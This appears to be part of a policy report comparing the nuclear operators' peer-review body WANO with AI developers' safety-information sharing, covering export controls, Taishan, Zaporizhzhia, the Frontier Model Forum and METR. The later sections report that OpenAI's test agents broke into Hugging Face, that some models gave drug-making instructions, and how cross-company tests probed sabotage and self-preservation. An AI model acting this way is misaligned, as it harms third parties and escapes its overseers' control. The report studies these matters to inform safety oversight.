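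WANO's board approved the recommendations in October 2011 and turned them into 12 projects. By 2018, WANO had reported in Nuclear Plant Journal that it had delivered all of them, but some fell short of the original ambition.

| Aim in 2011 | What WANO did by 2018 |
|---|---|
| Review plants more often than every six years | Introduced a four-year cycle, with a follow-up visit halfway |
| Cover emergencies and severe accidents | Completed projects on emergency preparedness and severe accident management |
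| Examine the storage of used fuel | Made it part of peer reviews, which now cover how quickly a plant can respond if a fuel pool loses cooling or water |
| Help members in an emergency | Set up a support plan and early notification of events |
| Take some role in questions of design | Began checking how plants manage vital design features, but not whether the design is adequate |
| Become more transparent | Explained its methods but kept its findings confidential |

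The more frequent reviews were a clear improvement. In World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation*, Felgate admitted soon after the Fukushima accident that one review every six years was not enough. Reviews that cover emergencies and used fuel also address weaknesses that the accident exposed.

Design proved much harder. WANO had set out to examine how robust plants' designs were, a goal that NS Energy described in 2013 as tricky and one of WANO's most ambitious. The owner and the national regulator still have to judge whether a plant can withstand a large enough flood, as they had to in Japan.

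### Finding faults and reducing risk

The cases show that peer reviewers can find serious weaknesses and that companies share useful warnings with each other, including across borders. INPO identified the failings at Peach Bottom more than two years before the regulator closed the plant, and Duke drew on French experience. The cases do not show how much reviews reduce the risk of an accident.

A statistical study would have to account for how plants come to be reviewed. The IAEA's safety missions go almost entirely to plants whose governments invite them, and Washington found that the agency had never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. Governments that ask for a review may already care more about safety than others do, so if their plants performed better afterwards, the mission might not be the reason.

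WANO gives extra attention to plants that are doing badly, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose that 100 reactors each average one unplanned shutdown a year, and that the number varies only by chance. In any year, about eight of them will have three or more. If WANO sent help to those eight, they would probably average about one each the next year. Their shutdowns would have fallen by at least two-thirds even if the help had been useless.

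A fairer test would compare recently reviewed plants with similar plants still awaiting review. WANO is well placed to do this because it has the dates and findings of its reviews and each reactor's performance figures. The switch from a six-year to a four-year cycle offered a particularly good opportunity, because some plants were reviewed sooner than the old timetable required. Such a study could show whether reviews reduce unplanned shutdowns, maintenance backlogs or repeated mistakes.

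Meltdowns are too rare for a study to directly measure how peer reviews affect them. Suppose that without peer review, each of the world's 460 or so reactors would have one meltdown every 10,000 years on average, and that reviews halve the risk. Over a century, the expected number of meltdowns would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. But even if reviews had no effect, there would be about a one-in-six chance of two or fewer meltdowns. A century of accident records might therefore fail to show that reviews had halved the risk.

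China's record is no easier to interpret, because WANO stepped up its reviews there just as the regulator was ordering safety upgrades. Visits by foreign reviewers may well have made Chinese plants safer, but the plants' high scores and clean accident record would look much the same if the regulator, newer equipment or the operators' own experience were mainly responsible.

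## What happened to the exchange when governments fell out

American, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian operators all still belong to WANO, despite eight years of tighter American controls on nuclear trade with China and more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine. But a company can stay a member by paying its fees and attending a meeting every two years, while keeping foreign engineers out of its plants or letting them in and telling them nothing useful.

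Whether the exchange survived depends on whether companies stayed in WANO, whether their staff kept visiting one another, and whether they kept sharing details that would help an engineer fix something. Membership lists show which companies stayed, and news reports sometimes mention visits. Companies mostly share these details under confidentiality agreements, so the evidence for that sharing is indirect.

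| Case | Membership | Visits | Useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1989 | Both joined | Yes, starting with Catawba and Zaporizhzhia | Little on record, and Russia stayed outside one valuable American forum until 2017 |
| United States and China since 2018 | Continued | At least one Chinese mission to an American plant | Possible with American approval, but narrower than before |
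| Taishan, 2021 | Continued | No WANO visit publicly known | Some passed through suppliers, owners and governments |
| Russia and Ukraine since 2022 | Continued | Practically impossible at Zaporizhzhia in late 2022 | Some, mostly by remote means |
| China and Russia at Tianwan | Continued | Likely, but WANO publishes no list | Likely, since Russia supplies reactors and fuel |

### Soviet and American crews in 1989

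The American-Soviet plant visits of 1989 began with Catawba, in South Carolina, and Zaporizhzhia, in Soviet Ukraine. Duke Power, which operated Catawba, was run by William Lee, INPO's board chairman in 1980. The two plants were a sensible match because their crews could compare how they ran broadly similar equipment. Both have pressurised water reactors, in which high pressure stops the water around the fuel from boiling, while Chernobyl had a very different design. The public record does not show what the crews learned.

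These visits are a weak test of whether safety exchange can survive hostility, because relations were improving at the time. The Soviet atomic power minister had co-hosted WANO's founding meeting, so both governments evidently wanted the contact. The visitors also did not have to list weaknesses, since WANO did not run its first pilot peer reviews until 1992.

Russian operators had access to WANO's services from the start, but not to everything that INPO, the American industry body, offered foreign companies. Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News in 2017 that INPO's international forum, which he called very valuable, had "pretty much excluded" Russia and the former Soviet bloc. WANO took over the forum that year, opened it to all operators, and scheduled the first meeting for December in Paris.

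Relations between Washington and Moscow were poor in 2017, so this is better evidence of resilience than the visits of 1989. But the opening, which Russian operators had waited 28 years for, was partly accidental. INPO had been cutting back its international work since mid-2016, which left WANO to run the forum.

### What American export law allows

American companies need government permission to tell Chinese engineers certain things about running a reactor safely. The rule, known as Part 810, controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance and does not exempt WANO. It covers ordinary power plants because their reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons. When the government revised the rule, the industry objected that other countries already sold the same reactor technology. The government kept the controls, as the US Department of Energy's *Assistance to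 Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) explains.

Under Part 810, American companies can share most power-reactor technology with countries on an approved list, such as France and Japan, and report it afterwards. China, Russia and India are not on the list, so sharing with them normally requires a specific authorisation from the energy secretary. The secretary needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the nuclear regulator.

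The rule applies to conversations as well as documents. If an American engineer explains controlled reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in Georgia, the law treats the conversation as an export to China.

Safety work has a faster route, and the US Department of Energy's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions* covers how INPO and WANO assessments are handled. A company must first work out whether the review team needs controlled technology. If it does, and some members come from countries outside the approved list, the company should notify the department at least 45 days before the assessment and wait for its approval, even if the department misses the deadline.

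An American engineer on a WANO team visiting Haiyang, the AP1000 plant that belongs to WANO's Atlanta centre, could probably discuss the emergency diesel generators without permission, because Part 810 does not cover equipment outside the part of the plant that makes steam. She could also hand over a published American report on pump failures, but she might need approval to explain what her own plant had privately concluded from it, because unpublished analysis of public information can be controlled. She would also need approval to advise on the pumps that cool the reactor.

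Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, her company's notice would have to name the safety standards her advice addressed. Within 30 days of finishing, the company would have to report what it had done. If her advice extended to redesigning the reactor, the fast route would no longer apply. WANO's reviewers do not recommend design changes, so the association's limits fit American law fairly well on this point.

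The US Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) defines operational safety as the ability to run a reactor in line with national or widely accepted international standards. But WANO judges plants against best practice, which goes beyond most standards, and it reviews reliability as well as safety. Industry groups asked the department to include efficiency improvements in the definition, and it refused. A cautious company lawyer might therefore clear an American reviewer to discuss some of a plant's weaknesses but not others.

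The fast route may not cover reviews of new reactors. It applies to help for existing reactors abroad, which the department interprets as reactors already operating, and a reactor awaiting a pre-startup review has been built but has not yet run. An American on the team would be wise to ask the department first, and an answer normally takes about 30 days.

Utilities had argued in the consultation that American advice on new foreign plants was crucial to those plants' safety. The department replied that sharing information during design and construction carried a much higher risk of spreading weapons technology. Both arguments have some merit, but the restriction affects China heavily, because it is building more reactors than any other country and has the greatest need for advice about inexperienced crews.

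Government-sponsored visits face fewer obstacles. Part 810 does not apply to visits that the American nuclear regulator authorises, and Part 810 itself generally authorises work by full-time IAEA employees. WANO's independence from governments has helped it keep rival operators together, but it is a disadvantage here because a company employee on a WANO team may need permission that an IAEA official does not.

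The law is more flexible in an emergency. A company may help when a radiological emergency threatens people outside a plant, if the department has written notice and does not object within 48 hours. The department can also give approval by telephone, but only after concluding that nobody else could deal with the emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the government to drop that condition because it could waste time in a crisis, but the government kept it.

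A 45-day wait matters little for a peer review, which a plant plans many months ahead, but more for the informal help that follows. For example, if a Chinese engineer phones an American he met on a review to ask how her plant solved a problem his plant now has, she may have to consult a lawyer before answering.

The controls also affect WANO's shared database. In 2017 Prozesky estimated that WANO received 95 percent of the reports on events at American plants that INPO's foreign members could see. By 2026 INPO was reporting that export controls had limited what it could pass on. Chinese and Russian members can read the database, so an American company that puts controlled information there is in effect exporting it to both countries. Unless WANO can restrict a report to certain members, French and Japanese operators may also lose details that American law lets them have.

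### The 2018 policy and the AP1000 plants

On 11 October 2018 the American government tightened its controls on nuclear exports to China. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion* (2018) presents the new policy as a response to Chinese efforts to obtain American nuclear technology, which officials feared China would put to military use. The department had already put requests to export nuclear technology to China under its Part 810 rules on hold, according to World Nuclear News' *USA announces China export policy*.

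The policy still allowed some nuclear trade. NRC's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018) set a presumption of approval for equipment exports to continuing projects such as the AP1000, subject to checks on the buyer. Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) notes that China was building these reactors under a 2007 technology transfer agreement. The policy was much stricter on small and advanced reactors. NEI's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*, a notice from the American industry's trade association, reported a presumption of denial for several categories of technology and new restrictions on trade with CGN.

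CGN came under further pressure in August 2019, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American technology without a special licence. The listing did not affect CGN's place in WANO, which is a company registered in England and decides its own membership. CGN's plants receive WANO's services through Paris, so much of their everyday contact is with French and other European operators. CGN therefore probably depended less on American colleagues than the other large Chinese group, which Washington had not singled out.

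The operators of AP1000 plants had more to lose. In September 2018, about three weeks before the new policy, Sanmen 1 became the first AP1000 to enter commercial operation. Southern Nuclear's first AP1000, at Vogtle in Georgia, did not do so until July 2023. For almost five years, only Chinese crews had run the American design commercially, so the Americans had good reason to keep in touch with them.

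The best public evidence that the exchange continued is Han Jie's repair mission from Sanmen to Vogtle. Vogtle's AP1000s started so recently that the mission almost certainly came after both the 2018 policy and CGN's listing. It also involved useful detail, because a technician needs that to repair equipment.

American law makes it easier for a Chinese technician to help repair an American reactor than for an American engineer to advise on the design of a Chinese one. The US Department of Energy reasoned in 2015 that work to improve an American plant was not assistance to a foreign country, and that anything foreign visitors learned incidentally did not pose a significant proliferation risk. The American host must still get written approval before showing visitors controlled technology.

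One visit, described only by the Chinese side, is not enough to show that AP1000 operators have regular contact. Haiyang's membership of the Atlanta centre gives its staff an ongoing connection with American operators, but Part 810 also applies to what they hear there. The evidence indicates only that membership continued, at least one valuable visit took place, and American law restricted what the American side could share.

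### Damaged fuel at Taishan

Taishan, about 130 kilometres west of Hong Kong, has two French-designed EPR reactors. CGN owns 51 percent of the plant, the French operator EDF 30 percent, and a provincial energy company the rest. CGN and EDF both belong to WANO's Paris centre. If WANO's exchange could replace official channels when a plant had trouble, Taishan would have been a promising place for that.

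A reactor's fuel rods are thin metal tubes filled with fuel. If a tube cracks, radioactive gases leak into the cooling water, which still has other barriers around it. Gallier (2021) reports in *Taishan spent three days in the spotlight*, an article for the American Nuclear Society, that a handful of the more than 60,000 fuel rods in Taishan 1 developed such leaks. Gallier describes this as an operating problem and not a threat to the public. Reports of an imminent danger came from an American permit application.

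| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Taishan 1 stops for its first refuelling, and operators later detect rising levels of gas in the cooling water |
| Late May 2021 | Framatome, the reactor's designer, tells the US Energy Department about a possible problem |
| 3 June | Framatome asks the department for permission to give operational safety assistance |
| 8 June | Framatome asks it to decide faster |
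| 14 June | The request is in the news, and EDF says it has called for an extraordinary meeting of the plant's board |
| 30 July | CGN shuts the reactor down to investigate |

The dates of Framatome's contacts with Washington come from WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021), which relies on documents that CNN obtained. CNN wrote that Framatome wanted a waiver. Nuclear Engineering International found CNN's account confusing and pointed out that CGN was on the Entity List. But the Commerce Department runs that list, and Framatome had applied to the Energy Department for "operational safety assistance", which is the wording of Part 810, the Energy Department's export rule. Part 810 was therefore probably the main obstacle.

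Framatome is a French company, mostly owned by EDF, but American export controls can still apply to American technology abroad. A company that exports controlled technology from the United States must make the recipient agree not to pass it on without American consent. If Framatome's help drew on American technology or staff, the company would have needed American permission to provide it, even though the reactor was French and the customer Chinese.

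Framatome may also have chosen its alarming language to get a quicker answer. Under the ordinary safety route, the department had 45 days to decide, until 18 July. The emergency route is much faster but requires a "current or imminent radiological emergency". Framatome's warning of an "imminent radiological threat", which BNN Bloomberg's *China says nuclear plant operating safely after radiation report* quotes from CNN, is close to that wording. American officials told CNN that they did not see a severe threat to workers or the public.

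EDF also had difficulties. Although it owned almost a third of the plant, it asked for the board meeting so that managers could "present all the data and the necessary decisions", as Roxburgh (2021) reported. EDF may have already known a good deal and wanted a formal decision, but it would have had less reason to ask for the data if it had received everything it needed through WANO or its own staff.

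In July EDF announced that under its French procedures it would have shut down such a reactor. CGN had kept Taishan 1 running, and stopped it about a week later. Two operators of the same technology had disagreed about how much leakage to accept, which is the kind of difference WANO exists to bring out.

WANO played no publicly known part in this, though it may have received a confidential event report. The known attempts to get help and information went through Framatome, the plant's board, and the American, French and Chinese governments. CGN and EDF both stayed in WANO, but Framatome still had to apply to Washington, and EDF still had to call for a special board meeting.

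### WANO during the war in Ukraine

Zaporizhzhia, one of the first two plants to take part in the American-Soviet visits, became the hardest test of WANO's unity. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, but Ukrainian staff kept running it for the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom. That October, President Putin decreed the plant's transfer to Russian control, and Ukraine called the decree void. Shelling had damaged the site, and at times it lost the outside power that a plant normally relies on to cool its fuel.

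WANO kept both sides as members. Engkvist, its chief executive at the time, told World Nuclear News that the association had to "stay above geopolitics" and that he was in regular contact with both Energoatom and its Russian counterpart, Rosenergoatom. He said those conversations were free of finger-pointing.

WANO's board passed a resolution after the members met in Prague in October 2022. It called for every effort to prevent interference with the Zaporizhzhia plant's operators and promised that no member station would become isolated, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. Engkvist said WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review at the plant immediately, but could not until it was sure its people would be safe. In late 2022 he called visits "practically impossible".

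The reality therefore fell far short of the promise, because WANO's reviewers could not reach the largest plant in Europe. They completed support missions for Energoatom, but mostly by video. Like the remote review of Tianwan 6, these missions could not replace a site visit, especially for judging shell damage or the exhaustion of a crew working under occupation.

The IAEA got further than WANO. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, visited Zaporizhzhia in September 2022, and the agency then kept experts at the site. Engkvist said this was because the IAEA could negotiate with the warring governments and WANO could not. He and Grossi sometimes exchanged text messages in the middle of the night. WANO's distance from governments had helped it keep both operators as members, but WANO needed an intergovernmental body to deal with the armies around the plant.

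A second resolution followed at the 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi. By then fighting had also come close to Kursk, a Russian plant with Chernobyl-type reactors. WANO (2024) called military activity near both plants a "persistent and unacceptable risk to nuclear safety" and promised each focused support. It also told all members to review its advice on preparing for conflict and severe weather.

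The two resolutions show how WANO stayed united. In the second, it named the plants in danger, including an occupied Ukrainian plant and a Russian one, without blaming either country for the fighting or mentioning that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Many Ukrainians would reasonably find that hard to accept. But if WANO had condemned Russia, it might have lost contact with the company that had the most influence over what happened at Zaporizhzhia.

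Governments made the opposite choice at the April 2026 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Russia had claimed in its national report that Zaporizhzhia was now under Russian jurisdiction. Every EU member state except Hungary, along with Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, strongly condemned that claim in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Eleven other countries, including Ukraine, Canada and Japan, supported the statement.

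WANO can't avoid the question of jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia forever, because every peer review needs a host company. If the fighting stopped, WANO would have to choose whether to arrange a review with Energoatom or with the Russians who control the site, and either choice would look like a judgement on who owns the plant.

Attendance at general meetings shows no sign that the war has driven members away. Operators from 34 countries and areas attended in 2017. Delegates from 35 countries attended the 2024 meeting in Abu Dhabi, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*, and people from 38 attended the 2026 meeting in Tokyo. Some of the growth came from Ghana, Kenya and Poland, which attended for the first time in 2024. World Nuclear News' account of the Tokyo meeting mentions no new resolution on the war, which was still going on.

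These figures leave out a change in who works with whom. The European operators that have left the Moscow centre for Paris since 2022 can still meet Russian engineers through WANO. But the Paris centre now reviews and supports them, and the Russian practitioners who know their reactors best may visit less often. WANO has not published figures that would show whether they do.

American law added a smaller complication. Since its 2015 revision, Part 810 has required American companies to give ten days' notice before providing even routine nuclear assistance to Ukraine. The US Department of Energy feared that technology sent there could end up in areas outside the Ukrainian government's control. That worry was reasonable after Russia first seized Ukrainian territory in 2014, but the rule meant extra paperwork for companies trying to help Ukraine's plants.

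### Chinese and Russian operators at Tianwan

China and Russia stayed on good terms, so Tianwan shows how operators cooperate when their governments have not fallen out. The plant's first four reactors are Russian and entered commercial operation between 2007 and 2018. The two countries agreed on two more in June 2018, four months before the US government tightened its policy on China.

Trade between Russia and China grew during the war. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear group, had delivered three complete first loads of fuel to China since late 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026). Two were for Tianwan 7 and 8 and one was for Xudapu, another plant with Russian reactors. A Rosatom executive called it a record volume of fuel for a single country. CNNC finished the hot tests of Tianwan 8 in November 2026 and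 expects the reactor to enter commercial operation in 2027.

A customer starting up two Russian reactors almost certainly discusses them in detail with the supplier. Those conversations would happen under the supply contract even without WANO, so they reveal little about the association. A supplier also has a reason to make its product look good, whereas an operator in Hungary or Finland can be blunter about which parts break.

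WANO's contribution should be to add those other operators. Tianwan belongs to the Moscow centre, which gives Chinese and Russian operators regular contact, and Hungary, an EU country, has also sent teams of engineers to Tianwan.

Tianwan 7 would be a better test. CNNC loaded the reactor's first fuel in August 2026, so WANO's usual timetable would put the pre-startup review between April and July, in the fifth year of the war. WANO tries to include at least one reviewer from each of its four centres. If it did, reviewers from the Moscow and Atlanta centres examined a Russian reactor in China together, and any American among them may first have needed US government permission. WANO does not publish its reviewers' names or nationalities.

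## How AI developers share safety information today

American AI developers warn one another about some threats to their models, and several have let outside evaluators study unpublished information. These arrangements resemble parts of WANO, but they are newer and looser, and the main exchange has no Chinese member. Most of the evidence comes from the companies and the evaluators, and it shows what they agreed to share much more clearly than what they shared.

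### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023, runs the nearest equivalent of WANO's exchange of event reports. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). None is Chinese, and some American developers, such as xAI, are not members either.

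In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid) and poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them, including who those people might be
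- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum said this had helped companies make their models safer, but gave no totals and described no particular case. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share information every day or a few times a year.

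WANO requires its members to report certain events, while the Forum's members choose what to share. WANO's reports also cover an operator's own mistakes, whereas the Forum's agreement is mostly about models and the people who attack them. If a developer cut a safety test short to meet a release date, or its managers ignored a warning from staff, the lapse would not clearly fall under any of the agreement's headings. Similar neglect was a major cause of the problems at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse.

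The Frontier Model Forum has also begun to develop a common method for rating jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how to score jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

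Suppose one jailbreak is a sentence that anyone can paste into a chat window to get working attack code, and another takes an expert a week and produces only textbook advice. The method should rate the first as far more urgent. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework covers only one kind of fault, so it is much narrower than WANO's objectives.

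### Whether a Chinese company could join

According to *Membership*, the Frontier Model Forum looks for members with a proven ability to build or deploy frontier models, a record of safety work and a willingness to contribute. The ability requirement should not exclude the best Chinese developers. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can trail the leaders by several months and still meet it.

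Trust is a bigger obstacle. Developers can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to copy much of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to catch up, and noted that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had been accused of distilling American models. Members may therefore be using the Forum to warn one another about Chinese companies, which could hardly take part in those discussions.

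The law also makes sharing difficult. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Antitrust law matters because the members are competitors. Export controls might stop an American developer from explaining some flaws to a Chinese one, much as Part 810 limits what an American reactor engineer can tell a colleague at Haiyang.

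Suppose engineers at DeepSeek found a jailbreak that made their model write software for attacking a power grid, and it also worked on American models. An Anthropic engineer who found the same jailbreak could send it privately to five other companies under the Forum's agreement. DeepSeek could write to each company's security team, which might not trust it, or publish the jailbreak, which would also inform attackers. Anthropic, in turn, would probably consult its lawyers before warning DeepSeek.

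The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but it has not named them. A Chinese company might hesitate even if invited, because the Forum also sees a role for governments. Its paper on incident reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily brief a government agency on a new capability or on early results from its own tests. A Chinese developer that told the Forum's members about a weakness would therefore have to assume that the American government might hear of it, whereas WANO keeps its findings from regulators.

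### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, tested each other's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The two companies published their findings at the same time that August.

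Anthropic and OpenAI used models that were already public and accessed them through ordinary developer interfaces. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that they relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The testers then put the models in simulated situations to see whether they would, for example, help with a crime, sabotage a task, act to preserve themselves, or flatter a user who expressed dangerous ideas.

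None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3, which reasons through a problem before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of these tests was "new and far from mature". OpenAI said the companies had looked for bad tendencies without trying to estimate the full threat from each model.

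The exercise showed that rivals can agree on terms, test each other and publish unflattering results. A peer review examines much more, though. Testers using a developer's interface can see how a model behaves, but not how the company trained it, what its staff worried about or whether managers listened to them. The exercise also came too late to act as a pre-startup review, since customers were already using the models.

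OpenAI said GPT-5, which it released that August, was substantially better at avoiding flattery, false statements and misuse. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's tests helped, because the two companies had finished testing only shortly before the release and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix those problems.

A year later Anthropic used simulations to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. The simulations covered models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Both Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so an American laboratory can test those models without their help. This makes a Chinese model easier to study than a Chinese reactor. But if a tester finds a fault, only the developer can say how it arose and whether the next model will have it.

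### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to a plant visit is a pilot study run in February and March 2026 by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

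METR's work at Anthropic that autumn was more intensive. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because a developer that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one before the next arrives. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

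| | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | A typical WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks | 15 to 25 people for two or three weeks |
| Reviewers' employer | An independent non-profit | Other operators |
| Evidence | About 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use | Interviews, documents and watching people work |
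| Subject | The pace of AI research and what was causing it | How the whole plant is run |
| What the public gets | The conclusions, without most of the key evidence | No findings |

METR spent about 28 working weeks on one question, while a WANO team spends at least 30 on an entire plant. METR could therefore study its question in much more depth, but it did not examine everything that might go wrong at Anthropic.

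METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on an index that combines benchmark results, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that was.

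Readers cannot fully check those judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

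WANO keeps criticism of a plant secret but lets engineers from other companies see how the plant works, whereas Anthropic lets METR publish criticism but withholds technical details from other companies. If the reviewers had come from OpenAI or DeepSeek, Anthropic would have had to show its rivals the evidence it redacted or withhold it from the reviewers too.

METR had already criticised Anthropic publicly in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic did not exclude METR in response.

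In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the next report, after METR had read a private version of it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

These reviews count against the strongest version of WANO's case for secrecy, since METR published frank criticism and still received more access. But Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. A company with more to hide might refuse METR access, or grant it only if the results stayed private.

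Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents giving evaluators access as a substitute for publication. The company wants to be accountable to the public but says it cannot release everything relevant to safety, because criminals or competitors could use some of it. It therefore began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and it also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. One of its conditions is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. Staff from a rival developer would be poor evaluators by that standard, since many own shares in their employer and would gain if a competitor did badly.

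METR also investigates accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR published a study of how the agents had reasoned and worked together. The study resembles a WANO event report, but anyone can read it, so Chinese developers can learn from an American accident without joining an organization. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. All are American-owned, so American developers have had no comparable account from inside a Chinese company through METR.

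### Chinese commitments and contacts between governments

Chinese developers have made public promises about safety, sometimes alongside Western companies. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with 15 other developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to test their models for severe threats and to work towards sharing information. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments, which also covered safety testing and greater openness about what models can and cannot do.

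Both sets of commitments were voluntary, like WANO membership, but neither created a visiting team to check that companies kept them.

Developers' public safety grades are a reason to want a safety information exchange. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral. All three had signed one or other of the commitments. A failing grade from a campaign group does not prove dangerous conduct, and the grades cover more than the commitments do. Still, a signature is a poor guide to how outsiders judge a company's safety work. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global rather than regional problem, which is an argument for including Chinese developers in any exchange.

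The institute's reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. This could make exchange with China harder. When WANO's members visit a civilian power station, they can usually keep to civilian matters. A Chinese engineer visiting an American AI developer would be visiting a company that seeks defence work, and the same model might serve both its civilian and military customers.

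In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, Axios reported. If an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese company, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. That could matter a great deal in the first few hours, when the Chinese side might suspect the American government.

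An official channel is less suitable for the ordinary faults that make up most of WANO's exchange. A developer would first have to tell its own government, which would then decide whether to tell the other government. Framatome similarly had to go through Washington when it wanted to help Taishan. Engineers who want to discuss a strange test result need something quicker and less political. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge how well the channel works, because neither government has much reason to publicise an incident it has settled quietly.

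### Proposals for an industry body

One of the best-known proposals for a nuclear-style AI body came from three leaders of OpenAI, who in May 2023 suggested an international authority modelled on the IAEA. It could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. Unlike WANO, such a body would need governments to create it and give it power over companies. Its job would also be harder than the IAEA's in one respect, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it and sealing containers, but someone can copy an AI model to another computer and leave the original in place.

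Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report in The Information based on unnamed sources and relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

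Some of this resembles the work of INPO and WANO. Pre-release tests would come at the same point as a pre-startup review, and common rules for reporting incidents would go beyond the Forum's voluntary sharing. But the examiners would be auditors, not practitioners who take what they learn back to a rival company.

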